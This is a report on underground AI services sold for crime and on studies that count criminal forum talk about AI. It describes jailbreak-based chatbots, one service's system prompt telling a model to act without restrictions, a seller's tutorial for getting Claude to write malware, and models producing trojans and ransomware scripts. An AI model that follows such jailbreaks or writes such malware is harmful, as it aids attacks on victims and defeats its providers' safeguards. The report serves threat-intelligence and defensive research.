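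Researchers found two cryptocurrency addresses that only WormGPT used, which received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Payment records are better evidence of demand than a seller's own customer count, but they can't show whether customers got anything for their money.

To find out which model each product used, the researchers read the source code where they had it, looked at the hosting page, or recorded the traffic between the product and its server. In three cases this gave them only clues, so they put the same malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers, and trained a neural network to tell which model had written each one. This classifier scored 0.87 for both precision and recall, so roughly one attribution in eight was wrong. It always picks one of the six candidates, even if the product runs on a different model, but in these three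 cases its choice agreed with the clues.

| Service | Price | Model behind it | Main evidence | Share of answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Source code | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Traffic and classifier | 67% |
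| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Source code | 57% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Seller's statement and classifier | 21% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Seller's statement and classifier | 65% |

The other two samples, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts, and the seller accepted a forum's own tokens as payment. Six of the seven services in the table ran on OpenAI's models. When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March only four of the nine samples still worked.

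Price was a poor guide to quality, as the last column shows. The products did worse when their code had to work as well as compile. The researchers asked for programs that would exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. They got 50, of which 22 compiled and none broke in. More than a third of those 22 just printed text about the flaw. Seven programs did succeed on a training site of deliberately weak software, which suggests that the services could write simple, generic exploits but couldn't adapt them to a real target.

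The phishing e-mails were also unimpressive. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the e-mails the services generated, against 69% of phishing e-mails from before GPT-3.5. Participants were generally suspicious, also mistaking nearly 40% of the harmless e-mails for phishing, and they saw no sender addresses. All these scores come from 2023 models. A seller who puts the same thin wrapper around a 2026 model could offer a much more capable product, so the study's account of how the services were built has aged best.

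### What a leak revealed about WormGPT

The makers of the original WormGPT closed it in August 2023. CNews reported that so many people were selling fake access to it before then that the makers had begun to warn customers. Others still use the name, but Rapid7 writes that the current versions share no code with the original and are often simple wrappers around commercial models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks told The Record much the same about the versions it had examined.

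Unit 42 tested one of them, WormGPT 4, which cost from $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access. Хакер (2025), a Russian computer-security magazine, reports that the model wrote a script to encrypt PDF files on a Windows computer, with a ransom note and a 72-hour deadline. The script still needed manual work to get past common defences. Unit 42 calls WormGPT a "purpose-built" model, but the makers do not disclose its architecture or training data. A successful answer to a test request does not show whether the seller trained a model for crime or jailbroke somebody else's.

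In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a study that drew on the leaked source code of an AI service sold on the darknet for hacking. CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026), which relays the company's announcement, doesn't name the service, but Ведомости' *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* identifies it as WormGPT and its model as Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that runs on a good home computer. The seller's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the customer types anything, told the model to play an AI without restrictions. The service composed its answers from public articles on computer security. The seller also advertised port scanning and viruses that rewrite their own code, but neither feature existed.

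More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid, so measuring the danger by registrations would overstate the number of customers about twentyfold. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports the same findings, but it relies on the same study and does not independently confirm them.

SOCRadar, another company that watches criminal forums, found a post offering a WormGPT database with more than 19,000 users, which the poster dated to February 2026. SOCRadar calls the leak alleged, but Help Net Security states as fact that somebody breached WormGPT and exposed about 19,000 users. Nothing published connects this database with the code that Positive Technologies studied. Many sellers use the WormGPT name, so the two leaks may well come from different businesses, and an analyst has no good basis for combining the 200 customers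 from one with the 19,000 users from the other.

### Luciferus

Sophos examined a chatbot called Luciferus without a leak to work from. Its researchers found the chatbot's advertisement on 24 August 2026 on Exploit, a criminal forum, according to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*. The seller's account was four months old and had 21 posts. He claimed to run his own model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos couldn't verify this.

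| Tier | Price on the forum | Tier on the website | Price on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitor | $35 | Junior | $22 |
| Archdevil | $55 | Middle | $34.75 |
| Prince of Darkness | $75 | Pro | $47.14 |

Sophos pointed out that the prices on the website and the forum don't match, but didn't explain why. Each website price is about 37% lower than the forum price. A constant gap looks more like a deliberate discount or a currency conversion than carelessness, so the mismatch alone is weak evidence of a scam.

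Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple remote-access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control someone else's computer. It received source code and an explanation in Russian, but did not run the code. The test supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers direct requests for malware. It doesn't show that the malware works, or that the more expensive tiers are any better. Sophos also judged, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, no provider can restore the safeguards, and the service may outlast those that depend on a jailbreak. Because Sophos's confidence is low, the analyst should record the base model as unknown and note Qwen as a possibility.

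### Trim: from a tutorial to a product in about three months

A seller called Trim has a better claim to skill. In spring 2026 he joined a Russian-language crime forum and posted a long tutorial on getting Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, to write malware. He said he was selling nothing and wanted to earn a reputation. On 21 June he returned with AI Pentest Checker, a service that scans websites for weaknesses. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for Cato Networks, dates the tutorial to 13 March, but Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same research gives 31 March. One of them probably swapped the digits. Maor puts the gap between the tutorial and the product at "nearly three months", which fits 31 March (82 days) better than 13 March (100 days).

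Trim's product involves both kinds of attack that the analyst distinguishes. He had to defeat Claude's safeguards to build it, which is an attack on an AI system, but his customers use it against ordinary websites. By his account, Claude Opus 4.8 handles the most serious weaknesses, and GLM-5, an open-weight model, writes the reports. The product also includes 14 conventional scanning tools, which need no jailbreak.

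There is more evidence for Trim's product than for most sellers' products. Another forum member replied to the tutorial in technical detail and confirmed the methods, and Trim linked to a public gallery of scans. Still, Maor describes the product from the advertisement and doesn't report running it. The scanners could have produced much of what is in the gallery, since they find weaknesses without Claude. Maor calls the platform "commercially deployed", but Trim was giving free access to his first 50 testers and looking for partners to help him make money from it. The case does show that such a project needs few resources, as Trim said the black-market key for Claude could be bought for $4.

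Other ambitious products also consist of existing parts. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* reports that most forum offers that promise to automate a whole attack are built on open-source platforms for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies commission. The attack is likely to stall if the buyer can't interpret the output and start each next step himself. Cato Networks (2025) had earlier examined Nytheon AI, a platform of uncensored models on the anonymity network Tor. Its developers had added text recognition from Mistral and speech recognition from Microsoft's Azure. A seller can thus offer a working product without inventing anything, and knowing that it is "just a wrapper" is not enough to judge how much harm it can do.

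### The trade in stolen and discounted model access

Sellers of model access have less need to invent features, because their customers want the ordinary commercial model at a lower price. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, written for the identity company Okta, Kirk (2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90%. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The reseller CloseRouter asked $0.053 per million input tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) for the model GLM, 95% below the official price of $1.12.

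Some sellers get their stock from infostealers, malware such as FakeGit's StealC. Infostealers copy session tokens, which keep a user logged in, so a thief can enter the account without a password. Okta analysed infostealer data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which somebody had released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Kirk writes that the data contained thousands of unexpired tokens for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys.

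Other sellers open many accounts to collect free credits. Poison Claude, for example, sold access to Anthropic's models and paid for it with $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service. A configuration error by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. In one month, Okta recorded over 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at one AI video company, from only 251 IP addresses.

The victims' bills are the strongest evidence that buyers use what they buy. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* lists three recent cases: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at a company that tests AI, and $25,000 for a single software architect. Victims have no reason to advertise the thieves' goods, and they can compare their bills with their own records. The mail company, which pays for the model behind its e-mail assistant, can check its bills this way, set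 a spending limit on its key and restrict the addresses from which the key works. A thief who gets into an account may also find confidential prompts and uploaded files, a risk that Rapid7 thinks companies underestimate.

Other products run on stolen keys. MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool, comes without a model. According to Help Net Security, the buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a budget and provides a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 computers, or about five each, but Bitsight couldn't verify the number. Even if it is accurate, the findings may include trivial faults that any free scanner would report. Help Net Security says that the arrangement sidesteps the providers' safety training, but a stolen key gives access to the same model as a paid one. The key's owner gets the bill, and any suspension applies to the owner's account.

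Buyers of cheap access may also get a different model from the one they ordered. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from each of three unofficial resellers, comparing their answers with the official service's answers to the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service but around 37% through the resellers. Of the 24 offers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and another three deviated substantially.

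Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used such resellers. If a jailbreak paper reports success against GPT-5 through a reseller that actually supplied a weaker model, the published success rate applies to the weaker model. The analyst can also record how the researchers accessed the model in each paper.

### Why sellers exaggerate

Buyers of criminal software can't inspect it before paying and are unlikely to complain to the police if it disappoints them, Nikita Pryamukhin of the security company Solar says in Ведомости. He adds that some customers don't know comparable models are publicly available. The main customers are beginners, according to Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE in the same article. Beginners are the least able to tell a specialised model from a general one instructed to act sinister. A seller whose product fails can also easily start again under a new name.

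Forums offer buyers some protection through reviews and arbitration sections where customers can complain. These work better when a product never arrives than when it arrives but is mediocre. The protection is also incomplete. Lin and colleagues found no reports of fraud on the listings themselves, though customers were complaining about four of the services in other threads. Praise is unreliable too. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two newcomers selling access to AI models whose posts other members quickly endorsed, but outsiders cannot tell whether those members were customers or accomplices.

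Sophos also found that a forum's administrator had described a public tool, PolyEngine, on 10 April 2026 in almost the same words that someone on X had used a day earlier. PolyEngine is a packer, a program that wraps another program in changing code so that antivirus products no longer recognise it. The X post linked to the tool's public GitHub repository. The administrator may have copied that post, or both may have copied the tool's own description. Either way, his post adds no independent evidence that the packer works, and an analyst who counted the two posts as separate evidence would be making the mistake known as circular reporting. The administrator also claimed to have improved the tool with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but Sophos did not validate this.

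Sophos remarks that his position lends his posts credibility. The position shows that members trust him to run the forum, but it has little bearing on whether a packer evades detection. On the Admiralty scale, he might rate C (fairly reliable) as a source, while the claim stays at 6 (truth cannot be judged).

PolyEngine is the product in this section most relevant to the mail company, although nobody advertised it as an attack on AI. If the filter's classifier lets through files packed with it, that is evasion in the ordinary sense. Because the repository is public, the company's engineers can get the tool without dealing with criminals, run it on an isolated machine and see whether the filter still blocks the packed files.

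### What a purchase, a leak or a test can establish

A purchase shows whether the seller delivers and what a customer sees. It seldom reveals the underlying model, because customers reach it through the seller's server, unless the seller hands over source code or forgets to hide the model's identity in the traffic. If nothing arrives, the investigator learns only that the seller cheated one customer on one occasion. The seller may have recognised a researcher, as the DarkBERT seller nearly did, and may still serve regular clients.

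Leaked source code is the best evidence of what a product does, since it includes the parts the seller hides. But it shows only one version, and the seller may have changed the model since. Whoever leaked the code may have altered it or put a well-known product's name on it. An investigator can check the code by sending the running service a few requests and comparing the answers with what the code would produce. A leaked customer list is easier to fake than working code, because anyone can fill a table with addresses from older leaks.

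In a controlled test, the investigator chooses the requests and can give an ordinary model the same ones. That comparison matters most, but published tests often omit it. Without it, no one can justify calling the criminal product "powerful". If a free open-weight model writes the same trojan as Luciferus, Luciferus adds nothing to what criminals could already do. A fair test would give both models several requests of increasing difficulty, repeat each one, and run the resulting code against a machine the tester owns.

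Tests that identify the model require the same caution. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a known model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. They consider a mismatch alone weaker evidence, because an unstable service can also give different answers. A reseller that passes a test may later switch to a cheaper model. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified closed before they finished the paper.

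### The law on collecting this material

In February 2020 the US Justice Department published *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data from Illicit Sources*, a guide for private security researchers. It covers only US federal criminal law, so a company's lawyers would still have to check state law, civil claims and other countries' laws.

| What the researcher does | Position in the 2020 guidance |
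|---|---|
| Reads and copies open posts without replying | Almost no risk, provided she doesn't get in with a stolen login or by exploiting a flaw |
| Uses an invented identity | Generally lawful, but borrowing a real person's identity without permission may not be |
| Asks questions | Riskier, since a question can amount to soliciting a crime or make her look like a suspect |
| Supplies tools or information to win trust | May count as helping others commit a crime |
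| Buys back her own company's data | Prosecution is unlikely if she has no criminal purpose |
| Buys data that belong to others | May break laws on stolen card data or trade secrets |
| Buys malware to study it | Usually lawful without criminal intent, with exceptions such as software for secret interception |

If a purchase turns out to include other people's data, the department advises the buyer to set the data aside unread and contact the police or the owner. It also warns that the seller may be under sanctions, which can make the payment illegal whatever its purpose. It recommends written rules for staff, agreed with lawyers, and records of what each researcher did and why. With these records, researchers can explain their posts if investigators find them on a seized forum.

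The guidance predates criminal chatbots, but subscribing to one is most like buying malware to study, which the guidance covers. Stolen model access is different because every test request would use the victim's account without permission and add to the victim's bill. A researcher who finds a key for sale should tell the owner or the provider and not use it.

In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who test systems for flaws to get them fixed, but it doesn't make buying stolen data legal or stop private lawsuits.

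European rules differ from country to country. In December 2025, Portugal changed its cybercrime law to exempt researchers who look for flaws in the public interest, on conditions that include prompt reporting and no profit beyond their normal pay. The exemption covers finding flaws, so it offers little protection to a researcher who buys from a forum. Germany punishes people who acquire illegally obtained data for gain or to harm someone, but exempts acts that serve only lawful professional duties. In Britain it is an offence to obtain a hacking tool intending to use it for a computer crime. A written record of the researcher's purpose therefore matters in both Germany and Britain.

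The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies even to passive reading once a company stores what it reads. Usernames, e-mail addresses and private details in a leak are personal data. Okta found names, phone numbers or e-mail addresses in nearly 18% of one type of token in the collection it analysed. The law recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but a company that relies on that interest should keep only what it needs and delete the rest on a schedule. For most questions, the mail company would need only the product type, price and date, not names.

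### Ethics and the researcher's safety

Lin and colleagues had to consider whether their purchases could do harm even if they were lawful, because each payment rewarded a criminal. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and they worked with the university's counsel on rules for dealing with sellers. These included asking for a free copy first and never trying to identify the seller. They also followed official guidance on sting operations. When they tested public chatbots, they used one account, stayed within the daily limits and deleted the conversations afterwards.

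They then published 182 jailbreak prompts they had recovered. Of these, 127 were already on public web pages, which weakens the usual objection to publishing such prompts.

A purchase is worth the money if it would change a decision. The Malla purchases gave the public new information about a market that nobody had measured. If the mail company bought Luciferus, it would learn only that one more chatbot writes malware, and it would do nothing differently. It would do better to read reports from people who have already bought such products.

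Researchers who visit forums should assume that their registration will one day become public. A leaked member list from BreachForums, a large forum for stolen data, contained 323,988 records. Most of the IP addresses in it were placeholders, but about 70,000 were real public ones that could help identify people, according to TechRadar's *Hacking hub BreachForums hit by data breach*. Another leak, from a later version of the forum, became public in March 2026 and exposed 340,000 e-mail addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums Version 5 Data Breach*. An analyst who had signed up from her office with her work e-mail address would appear in such lists alongside criminals, who could then see which company was watching them.

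The seller of an underground chatbot can read every request, so a tester who pastes in the mail company's filter settings has handed them to a criminal. Downloaded tools may contain malware aimed at the buyer. For these reasons, companies usually leave such work to trained staff with separate equipment and legal cover, or buy reports from firms that have these. The small mail company would do well to buy reports and ask the firm how it obtained each item, because a report based on stolen data can expose the company to the same legal problem.

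## Studies that count forum discussions

The mail company's analyst learns about only one product from a purchase or a leak. To find out how much criminals discuss AI in general, she relies on researchers and security companies that collect forum posts in bulk and count them. Halcyon, a company that protects customers against ransomware, reported in June 2026 that posts about AI tools had increased 39-fold in two months, but the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* announces a study that found little change. Both may be accurate, because a count depends on which forums the researchers can open, which words they search for and what they treat as one item.

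### From forum posts to a number

Researchers collect posts with a scraper, a program that opens a forum's pages one after another and saves the text. The scraper can save only what its forum account can open, so it misses private messages, where buyers and sellers often settle the details, and posts that moderators deleted before it reached them.

The study that Edinburgh announced, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), is the largest of its kind. Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched CrimeBB for terms such as "LLM", "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". CrimeBB is the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forums and chat channels. If one post matched, they kept the whole thread, so that replies stayed with the question they answered. If a board's name matched, they kept every thread on it.

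This search returned 808,526 threads. Hughes and colleagues then dropped the 88% that began before November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many of the dropped threads probably had nothing to do with AI, since "model" can also refer to a phone and "prompt" to a command line. The same words let unrelated threads into the final sample, such as messages welcoming new members. The researchers therefore had to sift 97,895 threads, of which only some were about AI. The dataset of 100 million posts mentioned in the university's announcement is the whole of CrimeBB.

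Hughes and colleagues had too many threads to read closely, so they grouped them with a topic model. The software turns each thread into a list of numbers, so that threads with similar content get similar lists, and treats each cluster of similar lists as a topic. With a minimum of ten threads per topic, it produced 122 topics, plus outliers that fitted none of them. The researchers labelled 11 of the topics as AI-related. The 11 topics never contained more than 100 threads in a month.

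To check the model, the researchers looked at six boards devoted to AI on one site and found that it had classed 43.7% of the threads there as outliers. If it missed AI threads at that rate everywhere, the true monthly counts would be about 1.8 times those charted. A constant miss rate would leave the trend intact, but the rate is unlikely to be constant because new subjects start small, and nine threads about a new way to fool malware classifiers, for example, could never form their own topic.

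### Reading the threads

The researchers also read three samples of threads themselves. They drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the topics. For the third sample, they used a language model running on their own computer to sort all 97,895 threads by what posters said about *vibe coding*, in which a user describes a program in ordinary words and lets a model write it.

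| Label from the language model | Threads |
|---|---|
| Using vibe coding | 1,821 |
| Discussing it as a phenomenon | 432 |
| It changed how the writer works | 244 |
| It got the writer past an obstacle | 106 |
| Other | 95,292 |

The 106 threads in the fourth row were labelled as showing AI helping people do something they couldn't do before, which would have been the study's most important result. Two researchers read the threads and found that the detailed labels were almost always wrong, although about 80% of the threads did concern AI and vibe coding. A trial on 100 threads had looked acceptable because fewer than five of them carried either of the two rarest labels. Hughes and colleagues discarded the labels but kept the 2,603 threads as reading material, which brought their total to 3,203. A company that publishes a chart of such labels without reading the threads could make the same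 mistake without noticing.

The threads that the language model picked were longer and more detailed than the others. Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because the model picked threads that matched its instructions. The two random samples included other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums but absent from the model's selection.

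### What the Cambridge data contained

Hughes and colleagues found little technical disruption up to the end of 2025. Language models saved time for people who could already program, mostly on routine tasks and often for a day job or a hobby. Beginners gained little from them and kept using ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or to make malware harder to detect. Threads about criminal chatbots were largely requests for free access and speculation about the future.

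AI had caught on in businesses that were already automated and earned very little per item, such as websites filled with text to attract advertising, social media bots and some romance scams. Their operators used it partly to vary wording and timing so that platforms would not detect the automation. Even in these businesses, forum members described a lot of manual editing.

Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024, and forum members complained that most stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that providers' safeguards hinder large-scale misuse. This is plausible, but people who have a lasting jailbreak have good reason not to post it.

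Hughes and colleagues' main argument from missing evidence is that successful methods soon produce a market, so the lack of one suggests that a method isn't working well. When earlier criminal tools worked, forum members sold them, wrote guides and offered customer support. The researchers found no such trade in AI for running networks of infected computers or for knocking websites offline. The argument is convincing for goods that many forum members would want to buy, but weaker for methods used by small, skilled groups. The researchers acknowledge that their data leave out invite-only forums and private conversations.

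However, Hughes and colleagues think one decline in discussion may reflect success. Threads about writing web articles automatically peaked early and then declined steadily, perhaps because members had swapped methods and reported results until there was less left to ask. So a low count meant little use in one case and established use in another, and the researchers could tell the cases apart only because they had read the threads.

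### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which added 77,395 threads and brought the total to 175,290. The added threads average about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some of the increase may come from changes in what CrimeBB collected or from old threads that gained a matching reply, but Hughes and colleagues do not report how much.

The main change they describe is that forum members began using Claude for vibe coding in large numbers in January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Most used it for ordinary programming that supported a criminal business. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and others announced finished programs but couldn't sell them. Jailbreaks grew more elaborate, more sellers offered fake access to Claude, and demand emerged for agent skills. The researchers'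 overall conclusion was still that they had seen no evidence, up to mid-2026, of major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime.

This update was based on a more limited reading of threads. The researchers read 575 threads, after removing duplicates from 548 picked with the language model's labels, 100 from a keyword sample and 100 from a stratified sample. At least 95% of the threads therefore came from the language model's selection, a method the researchers had found misleading when used alone, compared with 81% in the earlier sample. A simple count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports the finding about vibe coding. The claim that nothing else of importance changed has less support.

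### A smaller study that includes closed forums

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) cover some of the forums missing from CrimeBB in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They worked with Flare Systems, a threat-intelligence company that employs Paquette and scans about 170 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They asked Flare's AI search tool "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" instead of using a keyword list.

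The tool returned 12,707 threads for January to July 2025. The researchers reviewed a machine-written summary of each and kept 163, about one in 78. These came from 21 forums and contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. In an earlier test, Flare's system had an accuracy of 96% and a precision of 90%, but neither figure measures how many relevant threads the search missed.

Dupont and colleagues excluded sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free AI tools. They left out the trading threads, for example, because these looked like attempts to cheat other criminals. But Hughes and colleagues found most of the practical use of AI in get-rich-quick schemes, so the two studies would have described the forums somewhat differently even if they had started with the same posts.

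The team then coded the 163 threads by hand. Misuse of mainstream AI products made up 24.4% of the coded occurrences, the market for criminal AI tools 22.8%, and members' doubts and worries 17.6%. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 250 occurrences, which would make jailbreaking, at 12.8%, 32 occurrences. A few more threads could have changed the order of the smaller themes.

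Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, and that forum members saw more promise in fraud than in malware. Hughes and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about that period using different data and methods, which makes the finding more credible. The threads from 2025 can't show whether this was still true after January 2026.

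Two of the limits that Dupont and colleagues list apply to every study of this kind. Police officers and security analysts post on the forums to keep up their cover, which inflates the count because some of the apparent criminals in the data are investigators. Members also keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, so the data lack the posts that would matter most.

### AI in the fraud communities of Dread

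Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, asked at which stage of a fraud people talk about AI. They studied Dread, a Reddit-like forum on Tor. They took the 20 communities that members of its main fraud community mentioned most, removed general discussion areas, marketplace channels and nearly inactive groups, and ended up with nine. They assigned each to one of six stages and searched all posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions.

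| Stage | Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards, card skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | False documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
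| All | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

The last two stages, where criminals take the money and launder it, contain only eight of the 1,102 mentions. Their small size explains only part of the gap, because they would have had about 25 mentions if AI had come up there as often as in the three middle stages. The researchers assigned stages to whole communities, so a post about robbing a bank customer with a cloned voice would count under Capability if it appeared in the hacking community. The eight mentions therefore show that people in two communities rarely discussed AI, but they don't establish that fraudsters rarely used it at those stages.

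Sundriyal and colleagues also report that AI mentions became 20.3 times as frequent after ChatGPT's release. They divided the later mentions by 35 months, but the period they give, December 2022 to January 2026, has 38 months, which makes the factor 18.7. The difference is small compared with the rise, which began from only 83 mentions in almost five years.

A small share of users writes much of the content that such studies count. On Dread, 8.8% of users produced 48.4% of the content, and just 89 accounts produced 6.8%, or about 25,000 posts and comments. Two or three enthusiasts could add several hundred mentions of AI even if nobody else were interested. Studies could detect this by counting the people who mention AI as well as the posts.

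Replies are another measure of interest. In the communities for stolen cards, where few people mention AI, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, AI posts got no more replies than other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues think that AI attracts attention where it is still new and has become routine among the hackers.

### The security companies' counts

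Security companies publish briefer reports with more dramatic figures, usually without their search terms. Halcyon's figures come from a conference talk by Cynthia Kaiser, who heads its ransomware research, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) covers the same analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm the numbers. CSO Online describes the counted posts as "AI utility posts", which suggests offers of tools, while Infosecurity Magazine describes them as posts that mention AI.

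Bitsight's figures, which Help Net Security reports, are more useful because the company compared AI with ordinary criminal topics on the same forums. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) gives a third count, from the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint.

| Company | Where it looked | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon | 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums, 5 markets | December 2025 to February 2026 | From 38 AI posts a month to 1,486 |
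| Bitsight | 16 forums | February to August 2026 | AI discussion up 45%; branded criminal chatbots down 8.7%; phishing down 8.5%; ransomware down 49% |
| Flashpoint | Illicit forums, encrypted channels, attackers' infrastructure | First half of 2026 | More than 22 million posts mentioning criminal AI toolkits |

Flashpoint's total works out at about 3.7 million posts a month, roughly 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February. The companies must have counted different things in different places, because no change in criminals' behaviour could explain a gap this large.

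### How the same forums can give different figures

Halcyon's increase of 3,811% is so large mainly because December had few posts. February had 1,448 more, which would have been a rise of only 72% from a base of 2,000. Kaiser also said that sellers distribute their offers through automated Telegram accounts. One advertisement posted 19 times in each of Halcyon's 77 channels would produce 1,463 posts, nearly the whole February total. That is an extreme case, and some of the rise is probably real, since Hughes and colleagues saw a change in the same weeks. Halcyon could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number of separate sellers.

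Halcyon's curve might also have looked different with another set of channels. Flare collects messages from more than 87,000 criminal Telegram channels, so Halcyon's 77 would be less than 0.1% of them.

Bitsight's results show how much the choice of keywords matters. Someone tracking only names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT would have reported that interest in AI fell slightly between February and August, but mentions of terms on the broader list rose 45% on the same forums. Both results are possible if brand names are a small share of AI mentions. For example, if they made up 100 of every 1,000 mentions in February, they would have fallen to 91 by August while the other 900 rose to 1,359.

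A list of search terms can also be too broad. In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 threads, 100 are about AI, and the word "model" appears in 5% of the others. A search for threads containing either "model" or an AI term finds 595. A year later the forum still has 10,000 threads, but 200 are about AI, and the same search finds 690. A researcher using this search would report growth of 16%, while one who searched only for precise AI terms would report 100%.

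Combining terms creates a similar problem. Bitsight found that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP (the standard behind agents' connectors) rose by 67%. Only indirect prompt injection is an attack. If it accounted for 30 of every 1,000 of these mentions in February, its mentions could have fallen by half while the total still rose by 67%.

Forum closures can change the figures even when people keep talking about the same things. Suppose two forums have 1,000 posts each, with 100 about AI on the first and 20 on the second. Police close the second forum, and its members move to a private channel. The number of AI posts falls from 120 to 100, a drop of 17%, while their share of all posts rises from 6% to 10%. A researcher can truthfully report either a decline or a rise in AI discussion.

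Closures of this kind are common. According to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026), disruptions and a reported police seizure hit BreachForums throughout 2025, and many of its users moved to a near-copy called DarkForums. BreachForums had supplied 27 of the 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, so anyone who repeated their study with the same list of forums could lose up to a sixth of the material.

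Help Net Security says police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably caused part of the 49% fall in ransomware discussions. The fall is therefore poor evidence that criminals are giving up ransomware for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Bitsight also counted 41% fewer data breaches in 2025 and warned that gaps in reporting had probably contributed to that drop. In the same year, the number of ransomware attacks that criminals claimed on their own websites rose by nearly a fifth, to 6,883.

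### Attention and use

All these studies measure attention. A post may come from a user, a seller, a sceptic, a journalist's source or somebody who has just read the news. Dupont and colleagues quote a member of the Russian-language forum XSS who had seen reports everywhere about a criminal chatbot called GhostGPT but couldn't find it. Another member replied that he had seen the reports too. Both posts count as mentions of GhostGPT, although neither writer had used it. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that when members discussed deepfakes and voice cloning in attacks on companies, they were mostly discussing news stories. If a company then publishes a rise in mentions and newspapers repeat it, the reporting is circular, because earlier press coverage has become evidence for new coverage.

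In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests that a better indicator would be the share of criminal products on sale that claim to use AI. Sellers have no reason to hide that claim, and a share depends less than a total on how many posts a scraper collects. But the share would also rise if sellers merely added "AI" to the names of old products, and Dupont says that "advertising does not mean adoption". To measure actual use, he looks to records outside the forums, such as the number of scams that victims report and phishing messages that defenders intercept.

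SiliconANGLE used the phrase "daily use" in its headline, but 22 million posts alone cannot establish that. According to the article, much of the tooling has since disappeared from public view. If so, forum counts could fall while use keeps growing.

### How little of the talk concerns attacks on AI

Very few of the posts in these totals describe an attack on an AI system. In the Dread study, the most relevant search terms, including "prompt injection", "AI bypass" and terms for jailbreaks, belong to a category that had 77 of the 1,458 term matches. That count overstates the discussion of such attacks because the category also includes "KYC verification", the identity check that banks carry out, which fraudsters can discuss without mentioning AI. At most, one post or comment in about 4,800 contained a term from this category.

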